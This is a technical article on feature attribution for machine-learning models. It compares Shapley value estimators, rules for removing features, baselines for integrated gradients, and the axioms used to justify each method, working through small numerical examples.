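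In the running example, the two exact matches require φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 1. The regression then minimises (1 − φ1)² + (1 − φ2)², which gives φ1 = φ2 = 0.5. These scores predict an output of 0.5 when only one feature is present, but the model returns 1. No simple sum can match all four rows of the table, so the Shapley values are the best additive approximation of the model.

In practice, KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the coalitions. Sarpong and Commey note that this introduces both bias and variance. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than sampling orders when they explained two decision trees, one using 10 features and the other using 3 out of 100. Large image models are much harder to explain. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge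 for a single prediction.

Newer estimators use each evaluation more efficiently. OddSHAP (Fumagalli and colleagues) fits a more flexible function than KernelSHAP's simple sum, but only to the odd part. After each evaluation, *ShaplEIG* (2026) updates a statistical model of v and picks the coalition expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. This selection is slow, and a run of 2,048 evaluations can take up to 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) combines ideas from both methods and makes the procedure 233 to 1,634 times faster at about the same accuracy.

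Rundel and colleagues compared ShapleyOG with KernelSHAP, OddSHAP and four other estimators on 15 games with 13 to 111 players, taken from image, language and tabular models. Averaged over the 14 games where every budget was possible, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at each budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It matched OddSHAP, the closest competitor, with as few as half the evaluations. OddSHAP was quicker when an evaluation took only a hundredth of a second, and other estimators were more accurate on some of the small games.

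### Exact values for trees, learned values for images

TreeSHAP uses the structure of a decision tree to compute Shapley values exactly, without sampling, given its rule for absent features. This works because a tree's output is a sum over its leaves, and each leaf is a simple game that involves only the features tested on the path to it.

The lender's two rules can be written as a tree. The first test is for a default, and a "yes" leads to a refusal. A "no" leads to a second test, on debts, where a "yes" also leads to a refusal. Each refusal leaf is treated as a separate game. The first leaf depends only on the default, which gets a score of 1. Only coalitions that contain the debts and lack the default reach the second leaf, so there the debts get 0.5 and the default gets −0.5. Adding the scores from the two games gives 0.5 for each feature, as before.

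Rundel and colleagues describe a recent way to do this calculation for large collections of trees. It uses the fact that the weight of a coalition of size s in the Shapley formula equals

∫ τ^s (1 − τ)^(n − 1 − s) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

Feature i's score is found by including each of the other features with probability τ, calculating what feature i adds on average, and then averaging over all values of τ. In the running example, x1 adds 1 only when x2 is absent, which has probability 1 − τ, so x1's score is the average of 1 − τ, or 0.5. For a leaf of a tree, the average over τ is the integral of a polynomial, which a computer can calculate exactly from about n/2 values of τ.

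Neural networks have no such shortcut, but a second network can learn to predict the scores. FastSHAP introduced this approach, and Covert and colleagues adapted it to vision transformers in a method they call ViT Shapley. They train an explainer network with parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = E [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φi(θ)]²,

where the sum runs over the patches in S. The average is over images, classes and random coalitions, drawn in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. They also adjust the explainer's scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). This is KernelSHAP's regression carried out for all images at once, so training never requires an exact Shapley value. Once trained, the explainer produces the scores for an image in a single pass. (The coalition values come from a copy of the classifier that Covert and colleagues fine-tuned to cope with missing patches, so strictly the scores describe that copy.)

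They prove that the average distance between the learned scores and the exact ones is at most

√(2H × (L(θ) − L*)).

Here H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), about 5.9 for 196 patches, and L* is the loss that the exact Shapley values would have. If training brings the loss down to L*, the error is zero. L* itself is usually not zero. It is 0.25 in the running example, because the exact scores miss by 0.5 whenever one feature is present. Nobody knows L* for a real image classifier, so the bound shows that training moves the scores toward the exact Shapley values, but we can't use it to calculate how far away they still are.

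Covert and colleagues therefore also compared the explainer with KernelSHAP directly, and found it about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 evaluations. Training the explainer took 19 hours for a set of photographs and 60 hours for a set of X-rays. That is a lot of computing to explain one image, but it can be worthwhile for someone with thousands to explain.

### SHAP methods that use backpropagation

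DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP approximate SHAP values without evaluating coalitions. DeepSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee's paper, computes Shapley values for each small component of a network and combines them by passing multipliers backwards, much as backpropagation does with gradients. GradientSHAP takes gradients at random points between the input and baselines drawn from the data, and multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. In effect, this averages IG over many baselines. Both methods are fast, but they are guaranteed to match SHAP's definition only if the features are independent and the model is linear.

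On the running example, DeepSHAP correctly gives each feature 0.5. It is wrong on min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where IG gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, because the output is 0 unless both features are present, so whichever is added second raises it from 0 to 1.

A network can compute this function as x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1). Between the baseline and the input, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so DeepSHAP gives the ReLU a multiplier of 1. The multipliers for the whole network are then 1 for x1 and 1 − 1 = 0 for x2, and the scores are 1 and 0. These scores add up to the right total, but they match IG's scores, not the Shapley values. GradientSHAP with the same baseline also gives 1 and 0.

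The difference arises because the two methods evaluate the model on different inputs. IG uses only points on the straight line from the baseline to the input, whereas the Shapley value switches each feature fully on or off, so it includes the case where x1 is present and x2 is missing.

*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) combines the two approaches by averaging gradients along paths that start from different coalitions. The paper shows that this method gives an interaction between d features only 1/d of its proper value. For the product x1x2 at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the scores would therefore add up to 0.5, although the output changes by 1.

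### Is the estimator wrong, or the Shapley value?

If SHAP scores do badly in a test of faithfulness, the Shapley value may measure the wrong quantity, or the software may have estimated the Shapley value inaccurately. How to fix an inaccurate estimate depends on the method used to compute it.

| Method | Main source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling orders, KernelSHAP | Too few coalitions | More evaluations |
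| TreeSHAP | None, given its rule for absent features | Nothing needed |
| ViT Shapley | An imperfectly trained explainer | Better training |
| DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP | Treating a non-linear model as linear | A different method |

Suppose a researcher runs KernelSHAP on a vision transformer with 2,000 evaluations, removes the patches with the highest scores, and finds that the prediction hardly changes. This is little evidence about Shapley values, because KernelSHAP can need 50 times as many evaluations to converge on such a model. The researcher can check by repeating the run with a new random sample. Exact scores for a fixed value function have no randomness, so any disagreement between runs is estimation error. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a method can make the same error every time, as DeepSHAP does when it returns 1 and 0 for min(x1, x2). The researcher can detect such an error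 only by comparing the method with exact values on a model small enough to compute them.

The same confusion affects comparisons between versions of the Shapley value. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that each version often has its own computational shortcuts, so a comparison between two definitions can include "algorithmic noise" from the estimators. A fair comparison would use exact values for both, or the same estimator with enough evaluations for both to converge.

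Sometimes a low correlation comes from the Shapley value itself rather than from estimation error. Potyka and colleagues found low correlations between SHAP scores and the weights of a logistic regression. A better estimator would not have fixed them, because even exact Shapley values do not measure the weights.

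## What does it mean to remove a feature?

A model cannot run with part of its input missing. The lender's model needs some number for debts even when we want its output without them, so every Shapley-style method needs a rule for replacing removed features. Covert and colleagues treat this rule as a separate choice from what to measure and how to summarise it. Because the Shapley formula takes the value function v as given, two analysts with different rules can explain the same prediction, calculate every Shapley value exactly, and still disagree about which features mattered.

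### Three ways to fill the gap

Let S be the features we keep, with values xS, let R be the features we remove, and let E be an average over the population. Sarpong and Commey list three common rules for removing R.

| Rule | v(S) | What replaces the removed features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(xS, x′R) | Their values in one reference input, x′ |
| Marginal removal | E[f(xS, XR)] | Values from random members of the population |
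| Conditional removal | E[f(X), given XS = xS] | Values from members of the population who share the kept values |

Suppose we keep an applicant's age, 19, and remove years of employment. A fixed baseline replaces the removed value with a constant, such as 0 or the population average. Marginal removal draws a replacement from all applicants, so it will sometimes pair an age of 19 with 30 years of employment. Conditional removal draws a replacement only from other 19-year-olds.

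*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes marginal removal as fixed-baseline removal averaged over baselines drawn at random from the data. The averaging can change a feature's score. For example, if a model returns x1², and x1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then at x1 = 1 a baseline of 0 gives x1 a score of 1. Marginal removal gives it a score of 0, because x1² averages 1 across the population.

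### Credit for a feature that the model never reads

The difference between marginal and conditional removal is easiest to see in a model that ignores one of its inputs. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. We explain the prediction at (1, 1).

| Features kept | v with marginal removal | v with conditional removal |
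|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for x2 differs. Marginal removal replaces x1 with values from the whole population, which average 0. Conditional removal uses only values from people whose x2 is 1, which average 0.8 because x1 and x2 are correlated.

With marginal removal, x1 adds 1 in both orders and x2 adds nothing, so the scores are (1, 0). With conditional removal, x1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 0.6, while x2 adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.4. The scores are then (0.6, 0.4), so x2 gets 40% of the credit even though the model never uses it.

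Both pairs add up to 1, the whole change in the output, and both are exact Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi stress that the theorem singling out the Shapley value as the only fair division applies once someone has chosen v, so it can't be used to choose v.

### The case for marginal removal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that crediting x2 is a mistake. It distinguishes an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Real income and real debts may be closely connected, but a clerk can type any pair of numbers, and only the typed numbers cause the output.

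To find the effect of some inputs, we therefore set them to the applicant's values and let the others vary as they normally do. Typing in one number doesn't change the distribution of the rest, so the average output is E[f(xS, XR)]. This method is called marginal removal. Conditional removal instead treats the kept values as evidence about the missing ones. In the example, if we learn that x2 is 1, we can infer that x1 is probably high, but typing 1 into the box for x2 has no effect on x1 or on the output.

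This argument requires no theory about how income and debts affect each other in the world. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal and used marginal removal as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude from the argument that marginal removal should have been the definition instead.

They also tested the two rules on measurements from smartphone sensors. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four measurements, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared each feature's score under each rule with the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Marginal removal's scores were closer to that product, but using a linear model nearly guaranteed this result, as in Chen and colleagues' loan test, so the causal argument is stronger support for their position.

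### The case for realistic inputs

Marginal removal runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two, just as a loan's total repayment is the monthly payment times the number of months. Replacing only the total produces a loan whose total doesn't match its payments. The model wasn't trained on such loans, so its output for them may be arbitrary, yet that output affects the explanation of an ordinary loan. Because the explanations rely on unrealistic inputs, someone can also build a model whose explanations are misleading.

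In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) used artificial data to measure the problem. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. Every record has a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99% of records, all the features are noisy readings of that value. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector classified every record correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five features.

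With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when there was almost no noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. Marginal removal did worse because it combined features from records with different hidden values, which created new outliers, so the detector still flagged inputs after the five suspicious features were gone. This case is especially hard for marginal removal because outlier detectors are designed to react to unusual combinations. Other models may react less strongly, but their training doesn't ensure this.

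Frye and colleagues base their second argument on models that behave alike. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the population, the marginal score for sex was zero in the adjusted network, while the conditional scores were similar in both.

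Frye and colleagues argue that the zero score hides a bias that is still present. Whether the score is an error depends on what an auditor wants to know. An auditor can correctly infer from it that editing the recorded sex would do little to the adjusted network's output, but not that men and women now receive similar predictions, since other features can supply the same information. Conditional scores reflect that information, but an auditor can't tell from them which input the model gets it from, because two models that agree on all realistic inputs always get identical conditional scores, even if one uses sex directly and the other reconstructs it from occupation and marital status.

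### The cost of conditional removal

Conditional removal also requires an estimate of how the missing features are distributed for every group of kept features, and real datasets rarely contain enough similar people. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if an analyst uses only exact matches, and nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's values, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model does. Keeping any single feature leaves only the applicant as a match, so the first feature added gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders divides that credit equally.

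They showed this with records of 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that used only three of ten features. Conditional removal gave credit to the seven unused features. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data eliminated exact matches between patients, and all ten features then received identical scores. Counting patients with nearly equal values as matches makes the scores less fragile, but the scores then depend on how close the values must be to count as a match.

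Frye and colleagues instead trained a second model, either to generate realistic replacements or to predict v(S) directly. This avoids needing exact matches, but errors in the second model carry over into the explanation of the first. Chen and colleagues derived a faster method for linear models with normally distributed features, though it still took six hours on a laptop for their gene data. Stronger correlations also slowed convergence, which can leave the ranking of correlated features unstable.

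Even when estimated perfectly, conditional scores depend on which features the analyst includes, a problem that Kumar and colleagues identify. If the example also includes a third feature, x3, that is an exact copy of x2, the model still returns x1, but x1's conditional score drops from 0.6 to 0.47, while x2 and x3 get 0.27 each. The two unused features together then get more credit than the only feature the model uses. The marginal scores are (1, 0, 0), and adding more copies would still leave x1 with all the credit.

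Two studies that both used "TreeSHAP" may have removed features by different rules. Janzing and colleagues report that the software has switched from its original rule to marginal removal. The original version estimates v(S) from the share of training examples that reach each leaf of a tree. Kumar and colleagues class this as conditional removal, though they note that it gives no credit to features absent from the trees. On a survey of drug use, Frye and colleagues found that the original version's scores roughly followed those from marginal removal.

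### Matching the rule to the question

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because conditional removal requires extra modelling of the data and marginal removal requires unrealistic inputs. Chen and colleagues argue that each rule suits a different purpose. In one experiment, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal removal gave BMI a score of zero. Conditional removal gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with the inputs, and lowered the inputs' scores. If the law forbade the model to use BMI, that nonzero score would be a useful warning of indirect use.

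Frye and colleagues explain that when a model is accurate, the v(S) used for conditional scores is close to the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. A feature's score then reflects how much it helps to predict the outcome. They checked this on the drug survey by predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible groups of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten features.

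Marginal removal is the better default for measuring a feature's influence on a particular model's prediction, because it never gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use. It is least reliable when features are strongly correlated and the model behaves erratically on unusual inputs. Conditional removal is better for finding out what information a prediction reflects, including information that reaches the model through other features. If the features are independent, the two rules agree.

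### A helpful feature with a misleading sign

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a case where conditional scores can mislead even in a problem with two features. A doctor tests a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, C averages 60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. C and Y are independent, so breakfast alone tells the doctor nothing about diabetes.

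But breakfast does help the doctor interpret the reading. Suppose G is 129. If C was 20, breakfast explains only 8 points of the rise above 85, and the probability of diabetes is about 99%. If C was 100, breakfast explains 40 points, and the probability is below 0.1%. For a given G, an accurate prediction therefore falls as C rises, so conditional removal tends to give large breakfasts a negative score. A reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Statisticians call a feature like C a suppressor, because it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

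Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. It scores what feature j adds to a group S as

E[Y, given Xj and do(S)] − E[Y, given do(S)],

where do(S) means setting the features in S by intervention instead of observing them. If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it no longer carries information about diabetes or breakfast, so knowing C doesn't help to predict Y. C scores zero. Glucose keeps its credit, including the extra accuracy that comes from knowing what the patient ate.

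The method needs a diagram of which variables cause which, and its scores no longer add up to the change in the output. It also explains the outcome Y, not a trained model's output. The zero would be wrong as a measure of C's influence on the model, because a good model uses C and changing C changes its prediction. Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values, an earlier method that uses interventions but explains the model's output, still gave C a negative relevance. A negative score can be faithful to the model even though it doesn't show whether breakfast prevents diabetes.

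### What a score of zero means

A score of zero looks like the safest result to interpret, but its meaning also depends on the removal rule.

| Rule | Does an unused feature always score zero? | Can a feature that the model uses score zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Yes | Yes |
| Marginal removal | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional removal | No | Yes |

Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature's Shapley value is zero if setting the feature never changes the expected output, whichever other features are also set. They also prove that its integrated gradients score is zero if the model's output does not depend on the feature anywhere along the path. With either method, a feature that does affect the output can still score zero, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

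Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and we score the input (1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0). Turning on one switch raises the output from 0 to 1, and then turning on the other lowers it back to 0. Each switch adds 1 in one order and subtracts 1 in the other, so both have a Shapley value of zero, even though flipping either one at (1, 1) would change the output. IG also gives both switches zero if the network computes the function as x1 + x2 − 2x1x2, because the slopes on the first half of the path cancel those on the second.

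With conditional removal, correlation can give a score of zero to a feature that the model uses. Suppose the model is x1 − (2/3)x2 and the features are the two from earlier, with a correlation of 0.8. At (1, 1), adding x2 first raises the expected output by 0.13, because a high x2 makes a high x1 more likely. Adding it second lowers the expected output by 0.13. These effects average to a conditional score of zero, although the marginal score of x2 is −0.67.

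Raskutti and colleagues know of no general condition that rules out such cancellation, and of no evidence on how common it is. An auditor who needs to show that a model ignores a feature should therefore look at the separate effects before averaging them, or vary the feature while holding the others fixed.

### Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients

IG's baseline also has to represent absence, even though IG doesn't switch features on and off. Each score includes the factor xi − x′i, the input value minus the baseline value, so a pixel that matches the baseline scores zero however much the network relies on it. Black pixels score zero in gradient × input for the same reason.

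An all-zero baseline is common, and for many image models it is a black image. A network might recognise a panda by the black patches around its eyes, but integrated gradients (IG) with a black baseline would give those pixels no credit. A white baseline would give credit to the patches but none to the purely white fur. Any single-colour baseline gives no credit to pixels of its own colour, even if the network relies on them.

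*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines several baselines for image classifiers. Each rests on a different assumption about what a missing pixel is, and changing the baseline can substantially change how a reader interprets the attribution map.

The running example, min(x1 + x2, 1) at (1, 1), shows why no baseline is correct for every purpose.

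| Baseline | IG score for x1 | IG score for x2 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline (1, 0) represents an applicant with a default but no excessive debts. The lender refuses that applicant too, so there is no difference in the output to explain. The baseline (0, 0) represents an applicant the lender accepts, so the output does differ, and both features receive credit. Each row is accurate for its own comparison, but readers need to know the baseline to tell which comparison the scores describe.

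Other baselines include the population average and a blurred copy of the image. Blurring avoids choosing a colour, but it barely changes pixels in the middle of a large uniform area, so those pixels score close to zero whatever their colour. Expected Gradients, like GradientSHAP, averages IG over baselines drawn from the data, so no colour matches the baseline every time, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. One likely reason is that backgrounds vary greatly between photographs, so the difference between a background pixel and its baseline, xi − x′i, is often large, and even a small gradient can produce a large score.

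Even when the baselines are real photographs, the calculation still gives the network unrealistic images. The image halfway along the straight line from the baseline to the input photograph, for example, is a double exposure of both.

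## Do the axioms guarantee faithful scores?

A baseline or removal rule defines what a missing feature looks like, but not how to divide the change in the output among the features. Many researchers have tried to settle this with axioms, which are properties they think any good score should have. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of a test that isolates the attribution method's errors. If removing high-scoring pixels has an unexpected effect, the cause may be the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural images that removal creates. Axioms avoid this problem because it is possible to prove that a method satisfies them without running a test.

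### Seven axioms

Let φi be the score of feature i, x the input and x′ the baseline.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in the output | Σ φi = f(x) − f(x′) |
| Dummy | A feature that the model never uses scores zero | If f never varies with xi, then φi = 0 |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values score the same | If swapping xi and xj never changes f, xi = xj and x′i = x′j, then φi = φj |
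| Linearity | Scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the scores | φ(af + bg) = aφ(f) + bφ(g) |
| Monotonicity | A feature with a steeper effect everywhere doesn't score lower | If xi > x′i and ∂f/∂xi ≥ ∂g/∂xi everywhere between x′ and x, then φi(f) ≥ φi(g) |
| Sensitivity | If changing one feature changed the output, that feature has a non-zero score | If x and x′ differ only in feature i and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then φi ≠ 0 |
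| Implementation invariance | Models that always give the same output get the same scores | If f = g for every input, then φ(f) = φ(g) |

The next table shows which methods satisfy each axiom when the baseline is zero. In the Shapley column, absent features take their baseline values.

| Axiom | Gradient | Gradient × input | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No | Only for some models | Yes | Yes |
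| Dummy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Saturation makes both the gradient and gradient × input fail the sensitivity axiom. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), both scores are zero at x = 2, although the output there is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0. (Sarpong and Commey give the plain gradient as an example of a method that satisfies sensitivity, which this function rules out.)

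Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that gradient × input is complete for a ReLU network without biases, the constants that most networks add at each unit. Doubling every input to such a network doubles the output, so the gradient × input scores add up to the output.

Exact Shapley values satisfy implementation invariance, but some approximations of them do not. DeepSHAP works through a network one component at a time, so it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the product x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x2 and x3 first. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, even though the three features have identical roles and should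 each score 1/3.

Implementation invariance also applies only to the output the user chose to explain, so two classifiers with the same probabilities but different logits can get different scores when the user explains the logits.

### Same axioms, different scores

IG and the Shapley value have the same entry in every row of the table, but they can give different scores. An example is the function f = x1 × x2², which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1).

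| Method | x1 | x2 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | The slopes are x2² and 2x1x2 |
| IG | 1/3 | 2/3 | On the line (α, α), the slopes are α² and 2α², which average 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | The output is 0 until both features are present, so whichever joins second adds 1 |

Any weighted average of the IG and Shapley scores, such as their simple average (5/12, 7/12), also satisfies all seven axioms. The axioms therefore allow infinitely many pairs of scores for this one prediction.

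Each row of the table describes something true about the function. Raising x1 by 1% raises the output by about 1%, and raising x2 by 1% raises it by about 2%, as the gradient indicates. If both features grow together from zero, x2 accounts for two-thirds of the growth at every point, which matches the IG scores. Setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, which is a good reason to score them equally, as the Shapley value does.

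In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) call the Shapley value's equal split of a product naive. They prefer IG's split, which credits each feature in proportion to its exponent, so x1 gets 100/101 of the credit for x1^100 × x2. Their criticism makes sense to someone interested in how fast the output grows, but someone who wants to know what happens when a feature is missing has no reason to give x1 more credit, because removing either feature makes the output zero.

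Completeness guarantees only the total of the scores, so scores of 100 and −99 would also be complete here. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even scores that are both complete and linear can be no better than guessing at predicting how the model's output changes when a feature changes.

### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Supporters of both methods often cite proofs that only one method satisfies a given list of axioms. Shapley published the first of these proofs in 1953. He showed that, for a given value function v, only one set of scores satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity.

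Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which builds v from simple games. Each game has a set of features T and assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to the others. The dummy axiom gives zero to features outside T. Symmetry and completeness then require the features in T to share the 1 equally. Every value function that is zero for the empty coalition is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines its scores. In the running example, min(x1 + x2, 1) at (1, 1), v is the game for {x1} plus the game for {x2} minus the game for {x1, x2}. The score of x1 is therefore 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2.

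Peyton Young proved in 1985 that a single axiom, strong monotonicity, can replace both dummy and linearity. It requires φi(v) ≥ φi(w) whenever

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) for every coalition S without i.

If a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as it does in another, its score in the first game must be at least as high as in the second. This requirement is closer to an ordinary idea of influence than linearity is.

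Lundberg and Lee based their case for SHAP on Young's theorem and argued that the theorem doesn't need the symmetry axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi show that it does. Their counterexample is a rule that always adds the features in the order x1, x2, x3 and credits each one with the resulting change in the prediction. This rule is complete and strongly monotonic, but it gives x3 all the credit for the product x1x2x3, so it isn't the Shapley value.

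Both theorems take v as given, so an axiom can hold for v and fail for f, as when conditional removal gives credit to a feature the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi give another example. Let f = 100x1 + x2, and suppose that only the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur, equally often. The conditional score of x2 is 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1). Raising x2 always raises the output, but here it lowers x2's score by 24. This happens because x2 = 0 occurs only when x1 = 1, so a low x2 is evidence of a high output. A reader who compared the two scores could easily conclude that raising x2 lowers the model's output.

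Shapley's and Young's theorems also assume that each feature is either present or absent. IG changes features gradually, so neither theorem applies to it. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms once features can take intermediate values.

### From Shapley to integrated gradients

IG comes from an extension of the Shapley value that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, for games with so many players that each has a negligible effect. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection. Divide each feature's move from baseline to input into m equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and calculate the Shapley values. For x1 × x2² at (1, 1), the steps of x1 then have a total score of

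(2m + 1) / (6m).

This is 0.5 for one step, 0.42 for two and 0.35 for ten, and it approaches IG's value of 1/3 as m grows. With many small steps, a random order raises both features at nearly the same rate, so the path stays close to the straight line that IG follows.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain why IG is not the only symmetric method among those that add up slopes along a single path from the baseline to the input, contrary to the original claim by Sundararajan and colleagues. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same value in the baseline and the same value in the input. A method that follows a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others is therefore also symmetric. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four corrected sets of conditions, each of which only IG satisfies.

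| Conditions | What completes the list |
|---|---|
| A single path on which no feature reverses direction, and symmetry | Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point doesn't change the scores |
| Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, and no negative scores if the output never falls on the way to the input | Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, scores are proportional to the features' values |
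| Completeness, dummy and linearity | Symmetric monotonicity: the monotonicity axiom also applies between different features |
| Products divided in proportion to the powers | Continuity: the scores for better and better polynomial approximations of a function approach the scores for the function |

These versions apply to smooth functions or need small technical additions for ReLU networks. The theorems are correct, but they depend heavily on the final condition in each list. The fourth list includes IG's answer to the x1 × x2² example as an assumption.

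Symmetric monotonicity also rules out the Shapley value, though it looks more neutral. The slope of x1 × x2² with respect to x1 and the slope of x2³/3 with respect to x2 are both x2² everywhere, so the axiom requires the two features to get equal scores per unit of change. At (1, 1), IG gives both 1/3. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to x1 in the first function and 1/3 to x2 in the second, because it accounts for the first function needing both features to produce any output.

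Proportionality has a similar effect. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), the output is 216. IG divides it into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley scores are 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for dividing the returns on an investment than for explaining a model.

A supporter of the Shapley value can choose a different axiom, demand monotonicity, under which raising a feature should never lower its score if the output never falls as that feature rises. IG violates this for min(x1, x2) with a baseline of zero. If x2 stays at 1 and x1 rises from 0.9 to 2, IG's score for x1 falls from 0.9 to 0, because x2 is then the smaller of the two all along the path. The Shapley value of x1 rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi use a cost-sharing theorem to show that, under some technical conditions, only the fixed-baseline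 Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity together with completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance.

The uniqueness theorems show which axioms lead to which method, but not which method is more faithful. Someone choosing between methods still has to decide whether proportionality or demand monotonicity matters more for their question. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists.

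### Complete scores cannot be slopes

Completeness also conflicts with a property that makes the gradient useful. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region the output is w·x + b, with fixed weights w and a fixed constant b. The gradient is therefore w throughout the region. Srinivas and Fleuret call this property weak dependence, meaning that scores can depend on w and b but not on where in the region the input lies. They prove that no method can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness for piecewise-linear functions in general.

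Scores that must add up to f(x) − f(x′) can't satisfy weak dependence, which requires every score to stay the same within a region. Moving the input within a region where the weights aren't zero can change the output, and the total must then change too. Srinivas and Fleuret define completeness more loosely, requiring only that the scores and the input together are enough to recover the output. They argue that even this is incompatible with weak dependence, because a region's formula has one weight per feature plus the constant b, and a list with one score per feature can't hold the extra number.

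They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both features are at most 1, 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Input | Gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

All three inputs lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2, but IG ranks x2 first at one of them and scores the two features equally at another. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. It is a fault only if the scores are meant to measure sensitivity at the input. IG reflects the slopes along the whole path from the baseline, and for the input (1.5, 1.5), two-thirds of that path lies in the region where x2 has the larger slope.

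The same thing happens in the running example. At both (1, 1) and (1, 3), the output is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). IG gives (0.5, 0.5) at the first input and (0.25, 0.75) at the second. One list of scores can't both give the local slopes and fully account for the output.

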